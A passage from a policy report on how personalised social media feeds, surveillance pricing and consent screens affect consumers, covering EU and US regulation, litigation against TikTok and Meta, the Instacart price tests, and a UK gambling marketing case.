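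People with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. (Both groups were unusually keen.) The chronological feed therefore cut time on Facebook by about a fifth:

1 − 1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 21%

Time spent on Instagram fell by about 11%. People who lost Instagram's ranking spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. The chronological feed contained less uncivil content on Facebook, but more material from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and Instagram.

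These figures are now mostly of historical interest. In 2020 the two services still mostly showed posts from people, groups and pages the user had some connection with, so ranking could only reorder a limited set of posts. TikTok's feed draws on videos from strangers around the world. A chronological version would be close to random, and people would presumably spend much less time on it.

A newer experiment suggests that a ranked feed can still affect users after they switch it off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people to the ranked feed increased their engagement and made some of their political opinions more conservative, but moving people to the chronological feed did not reverse the shift in opinions. One likely reason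 is that the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the switch.

None of this shows whether people are better off for spending the extra time. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) approached that question by surveying about 800 Twitter users. In early 2023, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the posts that Twitter's algorithm had ranked highest for each user and the newest posts from the accounts that user followed. The users rated both sets without being told which was which, and said whether they wanted to see posts like these.

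Overall, the users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, but this was not true of political posts. Of the political posts the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set. The algorithm also selected more posts that attacked the other side, and these left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents.

Milli and colleagues then reordered the posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility, but partly by removing posts from people on the other side of politics. What people say they want is also an imperfect standard, since many of us would ask for documentaries and then watch something else. It still gives a second measure alongside viewing time.

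### Italy's case against TikTok

Italy's competition authority applied the existing directive to a personalised feed in March 2024, when it fined TikTok €10 million. The case began with the "French scar" challenge, in which teenagers pinched their cheeks hard enough to leave a bruise that looked like a scar. According to Euroconsumers' *TikTok fined for not adequately protecting minors* (2024), the main findings were that TikTok had done too little to stop such videos spreading and that the videos put users at risk, especially minors and vulnerable people.

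Most of that is a complaint about moderation, but the part relevant to personalisation is about how the videos reached people. According to the authority's statement, AGCM (2024), TikTok's recommender system profiles users and constantly selects videos for each of them to increase the time they spend on the app and so its advertising revenue. The authority concluded that this caused "undue conditioning" of users, who were stimulated to use the app more and more. The phrase is a literal translation of the Italian legal term for undue influence.

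TikTok disagreed with the decision. ANSA's *TikTok 'disagrees' with Antitrust decision* (2024) quotes a TikTok spokesperson as saying that French scar content had attracted an average of just 100 searches a day in Italy before the investigation. That is weak evidence of how many people saw it, because the feed shows people videos they haven't searched for. Figures on how often the software recommended the videos, and to whom, would be more useful.

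The decision shows that an authority can apply the old law to a feed without identifying a purchase. Its reasoning is harder to accept as a general rule. Undue influence requires pressure, and it is not obvious that an app applies any by offering a video the user can swipe away. Nearly every commercial recommender profiles people to hold their attention, so nearly all of them would count as aggressive on a broad reading.

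A narrower reading, based on the users' age, is more defensible. The authority stressed that adolescents tend to imitate their peers and can struggle to tell reality from fiction, and that TikTok had not taken enough account of this. Age is a vulnerability named in the directive, so the authority did not need to work out who else the feed might have influenced. An adult who watched the same kind of video every night because of depression would be a much harder case.

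### A duty to manage the risk

The Commission has mostly used the Digital Services Act (DSA) instead. Under the DSA, services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks that their design creates, including risks to users' mental health, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Articles 34 and 35, which set out these duties, do not mention transactional decisions or the average consumer. The Commission also doesn't have to prove that the feed harmed any particular person, because a company can break the law by failing to assess the risks properly.

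The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and has issued three sets of preliminary findings about design and user protection this year. The first, in February 2026, concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender system. The Commission said these features could put people in "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with something new. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

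In July the Commission issued findings on how TikTok protects minors. It also accused Meta of addictive design on Facebook and Instagram. According to Stanciuc's *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and could fine it up to $12 billion.

The preliminary findings of 6 November 2026 concern what TikTok's software chooses for each user, so they are more relevant to personalised manipulation than autoplay and infinite scroll, which work the same way for everybody. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmless with cookery videos but dangerous with videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok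 Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos, and make its controls easier to reach. TikTok already had a "not interested" button, but the Commission thinks it does not effectively reduce how often harmful content appears. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

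These demands would change the ranking formula. The Twitter study offers some support for them, since ranking by stated preference reduced the angriest material. But the people most at risk may ask for material that harms them. A teenager with an eating disorder might sincerely ask for more videos about losing weight, and a feed that followed stated preferences would provide them. To protect that teenager, TikTok would have to limit how often it repeats certain subjects, whatever the user wanted.

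The DSA's focus on risk management also has a weakness, because a company could write a thorough assessment, adopt several sensible measures and still run a feed that exploits a small number of people. The Commission would then have to argue that the measures were ineffective, which requires evidence of what the feed does to those people.

Enforcement has also been slow. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, counts the November findings as the fifth preliminary set against TikTok, with no far-reaching consequences for the company so far. The group argues that the Commission could already intervene. Preliminary findings are accusations that the company can answer before the Commission decides. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of global turnover, which would be about $11 billion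 for TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, based on the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

### American trials over design

In the United States, the first obstacle to suing over a feed is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a dangerous video, a person injured as a result can sue the user but generally not the platform. For years, platforms argued with some success that choosing and ordering posts is part of publishing them.

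Plaintiffs responded by suing over product design. An early success was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), brought by parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash. They sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because the parents accused Snap of designing a dangerous product, and their claim did not depend on the content of anyone's post.

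Thousands of families, school districts and states have since used versions of this argument against social media companies. Two judges handling large groups of these cases took different views of it in 2023. In the California state courts, Judge Carolyn Kuhl doubted that the law on defective products suited an app, but allowed claims that the companies had been negligent in designing their services. In the federal court in Oakland, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered each alleged defect separately. She allowed product claims about weak parental controls and missing tools for limiting one's own use, but ruled that Section 230 barred claims that the endless feed and the recommendation algorithms were themselves defective.

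The first trial of an individual's claim took place before Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay rather than the posts she had seen. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm, and awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Judge Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

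Negligence has an advantage over the EU's average-consumer test because, once a company's conduct falls short of reasonable care, the court compensates the person who was actually hurt. Under a common law principle, a defendant who injures someone unusually fragile generally has to pay for the full injury. A rare weakness that might defeat a claim under the European directive can therefore increase the damages in an American case. But each plaintiff has to prove what caused their own illness, which is expensive and uncertain.

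State governments had another way around Section 230. They could accuse a company of unfair practices or of lying about its own product. Section 230 covers information provided by someone else, which does not include a company's own statements about safety. New Mexico sued Meta under a 1970 consumer protection law, and in March 2026 a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million. The jury found that Meta had misrepresented the safety of Instagram and Facebook and exposed young users to sexual exploitation and harm to their mental health, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

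In August a judge added $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people, and ordered Meta to reduce addictive features and cap the hours that people under 17 can spend on its platforms. Meta said it would appeal. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told reporters that the 1970 law "was built for a totally different economy" and was not written for companies of this size or the way they do business, according to AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). AP adds that the $375 million penalty would have been about $3 billion if the amounts in the law had kept pace with inflation. That is a good reason to update the amounts, although the rest of the statute was sufficient for Torrez to win this case.

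The largest case was settled before a verdict. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it deliberately designed features to addict children, hid the danger, and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that when the trial opened in August 2026, the states' lawyer told the jury that Meta had put profits ahead of safety, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class. Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. That is about one month of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

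For teenagers, Meta also agreed to a "hard cap" on daily use and, according to Lecher's *Meta to pay $17 billion* (2026), limits on likes. AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the deal ties the reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube. Meta has a commercial reason to want this condition, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open another app, as the people who lost Instagram's ranking in 2020 did.

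A second Los Angeles trial, in a case two teenagers brought against Meta and Snap, was due in the autumn. Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) described the case as only the second of its kind to reach trial among thousands of lawsuits. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October. Snap settled with both plaintiffs the following Monday.

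The older law is not powerless, since the companies have now paid or been ordered to pay very large sums. But settlements create no precedent, and the appeals could still undo the verdicts. The cases also tested personalisation less than they might seem to, because Section 230 gave the plaintiffs a strong reason to attack features that are the same for everyone, such as autoplay, and to say little about how the software chose videos for each user. The finding of negligence does not show how much of Kaley's harm the jury attributed to those shared features and how much to the choice of videos.

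### Enjoyment, compulsion and speech

The companies' simplest defence is that people spend time on things they like. A streaming service that recommends better films will keep its customers up later, and few would call that exploitation. Busch and colleagues warn that careless regulation could remove features that responsible users enjoy and push vulnerable users towards services with fewer protections.

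Leaked Facebook documents offer some support for the view that ranking benefits users. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz reported in 2021 that the company had turned off its ranking for a small share of users in 2018. Those people hid 50% more posts, which suggests they liked the result less. They also scrolled further to find something interesting and saw more advertisements, so a longer session can be a sign of a worse feed.

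There is also good evidence that people use social media more than they want to. In a trial of about 2,000 Americans, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) gave some participants an app for limiting their own future screen time. These participants didn't have to set any limits, but on average they cut their use of the most tempting apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. The rest would have other explanations, presumably including enjoyment. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of personalised ranking from the effects of everything else that makes a phone hard to put down.

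People disagree about whether any of this amounts to addiction. The World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder but has no equivalent diagnosis for social media. In a 2025 survey of American Instagram users, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found that 18% thought they were at least somewhat addicted, while only 2% had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. Many people may be calling an ordinary habit an addiction, but on a service with hundreds of millions of users, 2% would still be millions of people.

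In the United States, the companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects ranking as speech. After a separate New Mexico jury found in September 2026 that Facebook had deceived users about privacy, Meta's spokesperson said the company had "a First Amendment right to manage those platforms" (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). The Supreme Court gave this argument considerable support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It compared platforms that select and arrange posts by their own standards to newspaper editors, whose choices the government may not normally dictate.

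That argument can conflict with Section 230. Eight weeks after *Moody*, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who had died after TikTok recommended videos of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. The court reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, they could not also be someone else's information, so Section 230 did not protect them. In a 2025 case against Facebook, another appeals court held that Section 230 did cover recommendations. Until the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement, the outcome may depend on where a family sues.

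In a footnote in *Moody*, the Supreme Court majority also left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online, without regard to any standards of the platform's own. This is the most important question for personalised feeds. Showing diet videos to one person and football to another, only because each keeps watching, expresses much less of a view than a newspaper editor's decision about what readers ought to see. A company that wanted First Amendment protection for such a feed would have to explain what it was trying to say.

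## Personalised prices and the limits of disclosure

Software that can predict how a user will respond to a message or a video can also predict how they will respond to a price. American critics call setting prices from personal data "surveillance pricing", and several states have banned it in some form. EU law only requires sellers to tell customers when they have personalised a price. There is little public evidence of how often companies personalise prices, and people often confuse the practice with other reasons two customers might pay different amounts.

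| Practice | What decides the price | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pricing | Demand, stock or time | A taxi app charges everyone more when it rains |
| Random price test | Chance | A grocer shows some customers a higher price for eggs to see whether they still buy |
| Group discount | Membership of a group, under a published rule | A cinema charges students less |
| Personalised pricing | Data about the buyer | A shop gives a discount only to customers it expects to lose |

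A company can combine dynamic and personalised pricing. A taxi app might raise every fare in the rain and then adjust each one for the passenger. Personalised prices can also take the form of discounts, so that nobody sees a price go up. The FTC gives the example of a pharmacy that leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy anyway, and sends discount codes to customers who seem to be leaving. This is uplift modelling applied to prices, and loyal customers pay more as a result.

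A shop can even change what people pay without changing any prices. If it identifies someone as a new parent, it can put expensive baby thermometers on the first page of their search results, and they are likely to spend more.

### Charging for tastes and charging for mistakes

A person's willingness to pay is the most they would pay for something, and a seller would ideally charge each customer just below that amount. Personalised prices of this kind can help poorer buyers. Suppose a pair of glasses costs an optician $40 to supply. One customer would pay up to $200, while another, who has little money, would pay up to $80. If the optician has to charge both the same price, it does best at around $190, selling one pair for a profit of $150. Selling to both at $70 would earn only $60. With personalised prices, the optician can charge the first customer $190 and the second $70, for a profit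 of $180. The first customer is no worse off, and the second can now afford glasses.

In *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill points out that the most a poor buyer will pay may reflect their budget rather than the benefit they would get. The glasses could therefore be worth far more than $70 to the second customer.

But poorer buyers gain only if a single price would have shut them out. If the optician had ten customers with little money for every rich one, its best single price would be $70, and personalised pricing would only raise the rich customer's bill. Willingness to pay also does not always rise with wealth. Someone without a car may accept a high price because only one shop is nearby. Critics accused the insurer Allstate of setting prices partly by how likely customers were to shop around, which can penalise people who are busy, ill or unused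 to comparing policies.

Bar-Gill's main argument is about people who misjudge what they are buying. Two people who will each go to a gym once a month might get the same benefit from it, but one expects to go every week and so will pay more to join. A seller who sets prices by willingness to pay then charges that person more because of the mistake. In the table below, a product is worth $10 to both buyers, but one believes it is worth $14.

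| | Buyer who knows it is worth $10 | Buyer who believes it is worth $14 |
|---|---|---|
| Single price | Pays $9, gains $1 | Pays $9, gains $1 |
| Personalised price | Pays $9, gains $1 | Pays $13, loses $3 |

The second buyer's mistake does no harm at the single price, but it costs the buyer $3 when the price is personalised. If the product costs $6 to make, the seller gains whatever the buyer loses. If it costs $11 to make, nobody should be buying it, but the seller can still make $2 by selling it to the mistaken buyer for $13, which leaves the two of them $1 worse off overall. Bar-Gill concludes that the case for legal intervention is much stronger when sellers set prices according to buyers' mistakes as well as their tastes.

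The seller doesn't need to know which customers are mistaken, because an algorithm that estimates willingness to pay will raise the price both for people who love the gym and for people who only imagine that they will go. An exploitative offer can also look cheap. In another of Bar-Gill's examples, a credit card has an annual fee of $50 and a late fee of $25. The card is worth $60 to a customer who will pay late twice, and the fees bring its cost to $100. The customer accepts it because they expect never to be late. A bank that could predict this might cut the annual fee to $30 for these customers only. The card would then look like a bargain but still cost them $20 more than it was worth.

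Charging people more because they like a product more may be unfair, but it doesn't exploit a weakness in how they decide. Charging them more because they overestimate its value does, and this is most clearly manipulation when the seller also encourages the mistake, for instance by telling people with a long record of unused memberships that this year will be different. Urgent need is harder to classify. A person whose phone is about to die may be right that a taxi home is worth $40 to them, in which case a $39 fare takes advantage of their situation but not of any mistake.

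The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't fit this kind of harm well. The mistaken buyer would also have bought the product at $9, so the higher price changed how much they paid but not whether they bought. Although the directive covers decisions about the terms of a purchase, the seller stated the price openly, and EU consumer law generally leaves traders free to set their own prices.

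### What regulators and researchers have found

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that sell pricing tools or advice to explain their products. FTC staff (2025) published initial findings the following January, based on documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey. These six had at least 250 clients between them, ranging from grocery chains to online casinos. Some of their tools can record how far a shopper scrolls or whether they watch a video to the end, and combine this with the shopper's past purchases and data from brokers. Several companies said their products increased clients' revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed an increase of 1–4% in profit margins.

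Those figures come from companies describing their own products, and they don't show how much personal data contributed. Some of the tools set prices only for whole stores, and some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices. The most disturbing examples in the findings are hypothetical, such as a company that promotes stress-relief supplements to homeowners during a flood. The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and they left the effect on prices for later work.

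In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which another commissioner joined, Ferguson accused the outgoing Democratic majority of rushing the findings out to get a press release before President Trump took office. The Trump administration then shelved the investigation, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025).

On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) began a new study of companies that deal directly with the public. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) names Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. Each has 45 days from receiving its order to explain what data and procedures it uses to set prices, so the first answers are due around mid-December. The orders do not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The earlier orders went to companies that sell pricing tools and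 know what those tools can do. The new ones may prove more informative because these companies know what their customers paid.

Researchers without access to companies' data have also compared the prices that sites show different users. Aniko Hannak and colleagues (2014) used data from 300 people to check 16 shopping and travel sites. They found some personalisation on nine of them, with prices sometimes differing by hundreds of dollars. A larger study for the European Commission in 2018 covered 160 sites in eight countries and found much less. Prices for identical products differed in 6% of comparisons, and the median difference was under 1.6%. Sites personalised the order in which products appeared far more often than they personalised prices. Both studies are old, and pricing software has improved a lot since.

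Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that the New York City Council has cited a whistleblower who said a large ride-hailing company charged passengers more when their phone batteries were low. Smalley adds that many people think grocers, airlines and ride-hailing companies use surveillance pricing widely, but that public evidence is limited. Companies do sell the tools for it, and some sellers have varied their prices by location or age. Apart from accounts like the whistleblower's, there is little evidence that a major company has raised someone's price because its software detected a weakness. How much customers gain or lose overall is also unknown.

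### The Instacart tests

The best-known recent test of personalised pricing found different prices for different people, but it did not find that personal data explained the differences. Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, ran the test in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union, using Instacart, which takes online orders for many American supermarkets.

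In each of five tests, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 products from the same store into their baskets at the same time, then sent in screenshots of the prices. They chose pickup when it was available, so that delivery would not affect the prices. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 supplied usable data.

About three quarters of the products had more than one price. For those products, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, the same dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Basket totals varied less, by about 7%, partly because people who paid more for one product sometimes paid less for another. At a Safeway in Seattle, 8% of the shoppers saw a total of $114.34, while others saw totals up to $123.93.

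Groundwork Collaborative calculated that a 7% price difference could amount to about $1,200 a year for a family of four. That is the gap between a family that always gets the low prices and one that always gets the high ones. If Instacart regularly reassigned people to new prices at random, most families would get a mix of high and low prices, and much of the gap would disappear over a year.

The researchers found only small, statistically insignificant differences in price by shoppers' age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. This doesn't rule out personalisation, because the 193 participants with usable data were spread over five stores, with only 14 at one of them, and the researchers didn't record how people browsed. Some volunteers also had to open an account for the test, so Instacart may have known very little about them.

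Instacart said it assigned customers to prices at random, without using personal or demographic data, and that most people saw the standard price. It also said brands advertising on its service may use data on people's behaviour to decide on discounts. A shopper could therefore get a personalised discount on a randomly assigned price. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart, which then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices and adding its own charge.

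Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December after the report raised alarm, according to the Associated Press story *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (Fortune, 2025).

Random tests can still be a step towards personalised prices. To estimate how a price affects different kinds of customer, a company must vary it at random, just as it must withhold a message at random to measure uplift. Instacart's chief executive told investors in 2024 that its software helped identify the product categories in which customers were more sensitive to price. The same results could be sorted by customer instead of by product, though the test produced no evidence that Instacart did this.

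One of the findings may fall under much older law. At a Safeway in Washington, a bottle of ketchup cost every shopper $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others. Under longstanding FTC guidance, a discount from a fictitious original price can be deceptive. A regulator could check whether the store had ever charged $5.59 without needing to know why some shoppers saw that figure.

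### What sellers have to disclose

Since May 2022, Article 6(1)(ea) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell buyers when a price "was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". Sellers don't have to say what data they used, whether the data raised or lowered the price, or by how much.

The rule also has a narrow scope. The preamble to the law that introduced it excludes dynamic pricing that only follows demand. The rule probably doesn't cover a random price test like Instacart's either, because the price doesn't depend on anything about the buyer. It also doesn't cover a shop that shows new parents expensive thermometers first, because the shop hasn't personalised the price. Passenger transport and gambling fall outside this part of the directive, so an airline doesn't have to give the notice when it sells a ticket.

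Companies can disclose more, as the dating app Tinder has agreed to do. Consumer groups found that Tinder was charging older people more for its premium service, and in 2022 it ended its undisclosed pricing by age. After talks with the European Commission and national authorities, it agreed in 2024 to tell users when software had personalised a discount and why, for example because they had shown no interest in paying the full price.

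New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires companies that use personal data to set a price, with some exemptions, to display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The National Retail Federation challenged the law under the First Amendment, arguing that such an ominous warning would mislead people when the algorithm was giving them a discount. Federal judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, ruling that the state may require sellers to make a plain factual statement of this kind.

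A notice that a price is personalised may be accurate, but a shopper can't do much with it. Suppose someone sees it beside a box of eggs at $4.59. Other customers may be paying $3.99, which would make it worth looking elsewhere, or $4.79, which would mean the shopper already has a good deal. The notice is the same in both cases. If every shop displays it, it doesn't help people choose between shops either.

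The notice also does not correct a buyer's mistake about the product. Someone who believes a $10 product is worth $14 will still think $13 is a fair price after learning that an algorithm set it.

Bar-Gill suggests more informative notices. Regulators could make a seller disclose the lowest price at which it had recently sold the product, so the shopper would find out about the eggs at $3.99. They could also make sellers tell each customer how much the product is likely to be worth to them. Bar-Gill doubts that sellers would have this information, because they have good reason to measure how much people will pay but little reason to work out how much of that is due to a mistake. This is less of a problem when people renew a subscription. A gym that knows a member came nine times last year could easily say so on the renewal page.

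Bar-Gill's most ambitious idea is to cap each buyer's price at what the product is really worth to them. Regulators would need to estimate that value for millions of purchases, and they have far less data than the sellers.

### How buyers react

Laboratory research suggests that short disclosure notices are unlikely to achieve much. The OECD tested several in Ireland and Chile and reported in 2021 that they did little to help people recognise personalised pricing and had no significant effect on what people bought.

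The wording of New York's notice could even reassure some people. According to *Demographic Pricing in the Digital Age*, people consider prices based on demographic traits fairer when an algorithm sets them than when a person does. They feel less judged by an algorithm and think its decisions are less exploitative. The research did not test legal notices, so it is only indirect evidence of how shoppers would react to New York's.

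The University of Colorado's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) explains that consumers' greater tolerance of algorithmic pricing does not extend to prices that follow time and demand, or to prices meant to help disadvantaged customers. One of the researchers, Barasch, said that people are still upset by demographic pricing when its purpose is social. So an optician who openly charged poorer customers less for glasses might face complaints, which would give sellers a reason to avoid the form of personalised pricing that is easiest to defend.

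### Competition and reputation

Supporters of disclosure can argue that it works even if most buyers ignore it, because a few journalists, campaigners and competitors may read the notices and act on them. Groundwork Collaborative, which doubts that New York's notice helps shoppers much, accepts that it might show researchers and regulators which companies deserve scrutiny. A competitor could advertise that it charges everyone the same price. As Bar-Gill notes, customers who learn that they paid much more than somebody else feel wronged, and their anger hurts the seller's business.

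A duty to disclose also simplifies the legal case, because an authority has to show that a seller personalised a price without saying so, but doesn't have to work out how the average consumer would have reacted. The Amazon Prime case showed how useful such a narrow rule can be, although the order of Amazon's pages was much easier to see than the reason for a price.

Instacart ended its tests within weeks of the report, which is good evidence that publicity can change a company's behaviour. But the publicity came from hundreds of volunteers who compared their prices, and a notice doesn't tell shoppers what others are charged. If the tests used no personal data, as Instacart says, New York's law would not have required a notice for them. Publicity may also have less effect once a practice becomes familiar. Bar-Gill observes that airlines have long charged very different fares for identical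 seats without much outcry.

### Bans and discounts

Many American legislators now want to ban surveillance pricing instead. By mid-November 2026, New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland had bans, according to Smalley. New Jersey's law, which the governor signed in July, applies to groceries. It covers personal data that shops collect with cameras and sensors as well as online, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The state also imposed a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). These labels let a shop change its prices in seconds, but they don't require personal data.

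Seattle's ban became law in October. New York City's council passed its own on 12 November by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. New York State's legislature had passed a ban in June, as Campbell (2026) reports in *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*. As of 19 November, Governor Kathy Hochul had not decided whether to sign it, according to Clark (2026) in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*.

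The dispute over the state bill is mostly about discounts. The Business Council of New York State says the wording would stop companies from offering certain discounts to particular customers. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, whose office helped write the bill, rejects that reading.

An exemption for discounts is hard to draft because a discount for one customer amounts to a surcharge for another. A shop that wants to charge some people $12 and others $10 could set the price at $10 and add $2 for the first group, or set it at $12 and take off $2 for the second. Each customer pays the same either way, so a law that banned personalised surcharges but allowed every personalised discount would be easy to avoid. A law that banned both could end the $70 glasses.

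New York City's bill exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent", including loyalty programmes and discounts for students and veterans. Transparency is a sensible test because when a shop publishes the conditions for a discount, customers can see what others pay and check whether they qualify. They can't do that when the discount depends on a prediction that they are about to leave.

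The EU has no general ban on personalised prices, although the Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act deals with pricing for minors and vulnerable people. Busch and colleagues recommend stricter rules for riskier personalisation, from a right to opt out, to a requirement for prior consent, to a ban. A right to opt out would at least let people who read a notice act on it.

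## Consent and opt-outs as protection

European law also lets people refuse personalisation, either by withholding the data it uses or by switching it off. In principle, this avoids the problem of the average-consumer test. Someone who knows that late-night offers are bad for them can refuse those offers without convincing a judge that most people would find them hard to resist. But the company asking for permission usually designs the request, and it earns more when people agree.

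### What the rules require, and of whom

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets a company use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds. For marketing, companies mostly rely on the person's consent or on their own "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the person's rights. Separate EU rules require consent for most marketing emails and most cookies, small files that websites store on a device to recognise it later.

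Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a clear action. The company must prove all of this, and the person can withdraw consent at any time. The CJEU has applied these conditions quite strictly. In *Planet49* (2019) it held that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, because a person who leaves it ticked may never have noticed it. In *Orange Romania* (2020) it objected to a phone company making customers fill in an extra form to refuse.

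The GDPR does not always require consent for profiling, but if someone objects to profiling for direct marketing, the company must stop, however strong its commercial interest. People also have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, but only when the effects are legal or similarly significant, as when software refuses a loan. Choosing which trainers to advertise would be very unlikely to qualify.

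The DSA adds rules on advertising and feeds.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 26 | Online platforms that show advertisements | Tell users the main reasons they are seeing an advertisement and how to change them, if they can; do not target advertisements by profiling with sensitive data, such as data on health or religion |
| Article 27 | Online platforms with recommender systems | Explain the main criteria for ranking; if there are several ranking options, let users switch directly and easily |
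| Article 38 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling |

The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores and publishes material for its users, such as a social network or marketplace. A shop that sells only its own goods is not a platform, so none of these articles applies to it, however much it personalises its pages. Articles 26 and 27 also exempt most small companies. Impulsiveness is not on the list of sensitive data, so an advertiser can target impulsive people without breaching Article 26. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but not to make it the default.

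Article 25 of the DSA bans manipulative interfaces on platforms, but the ban does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. Whether a consent screen is lawful therefore depends mainly on the GDPR's definition of consent.

### What a gambler agreed to

An English case tested that definition on a man whose gambling problem earned a betting company money. The claimant, whom the courts call RTM, sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its marketing in 2017 and 2018. He had lost £46,000, according to The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025). The company's records about him, which he obtained by request and through the litigation, filled over 2,400 spreadsheets.

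Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports that the company kept about 500 data points on each customer and updated them in real time. Its models used such data to predict what customers might do next. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* describes one model that estimated whether customers who bet before matches would also bet during them, and another that estimated whether bingo players would try side games. The marketing team could then encourage the customers most likely to do so, and it used their responses to plan its next campaign.

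The company classed RTM as a "high-value" customer and sent him at least 1,389 marketing emails in two years. The Guardian reports that he often deposited money as a direct result, and that the company wanted to "win back" his custom when he stopped gambling.

The company also had a system meant to stop marketing to people at risk, but RTM never triggered it. The financial thresholds were so high that a man on his income could not have reached them even by gambling everything he had. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be among those most at risk of harm.

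On paper, RTM had agreed to cookies and direct marketing. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) describes how. When he activated his account in April 2017, a banner told him that by using the site he consented to cookies, and he pressed the button marked "accept and close". For three months he received no direct marketing, because he had either opted out or never opted in. The company's records show that his preferences changed on 26 July, though he could not remember changing them, and the marketing began two days later.

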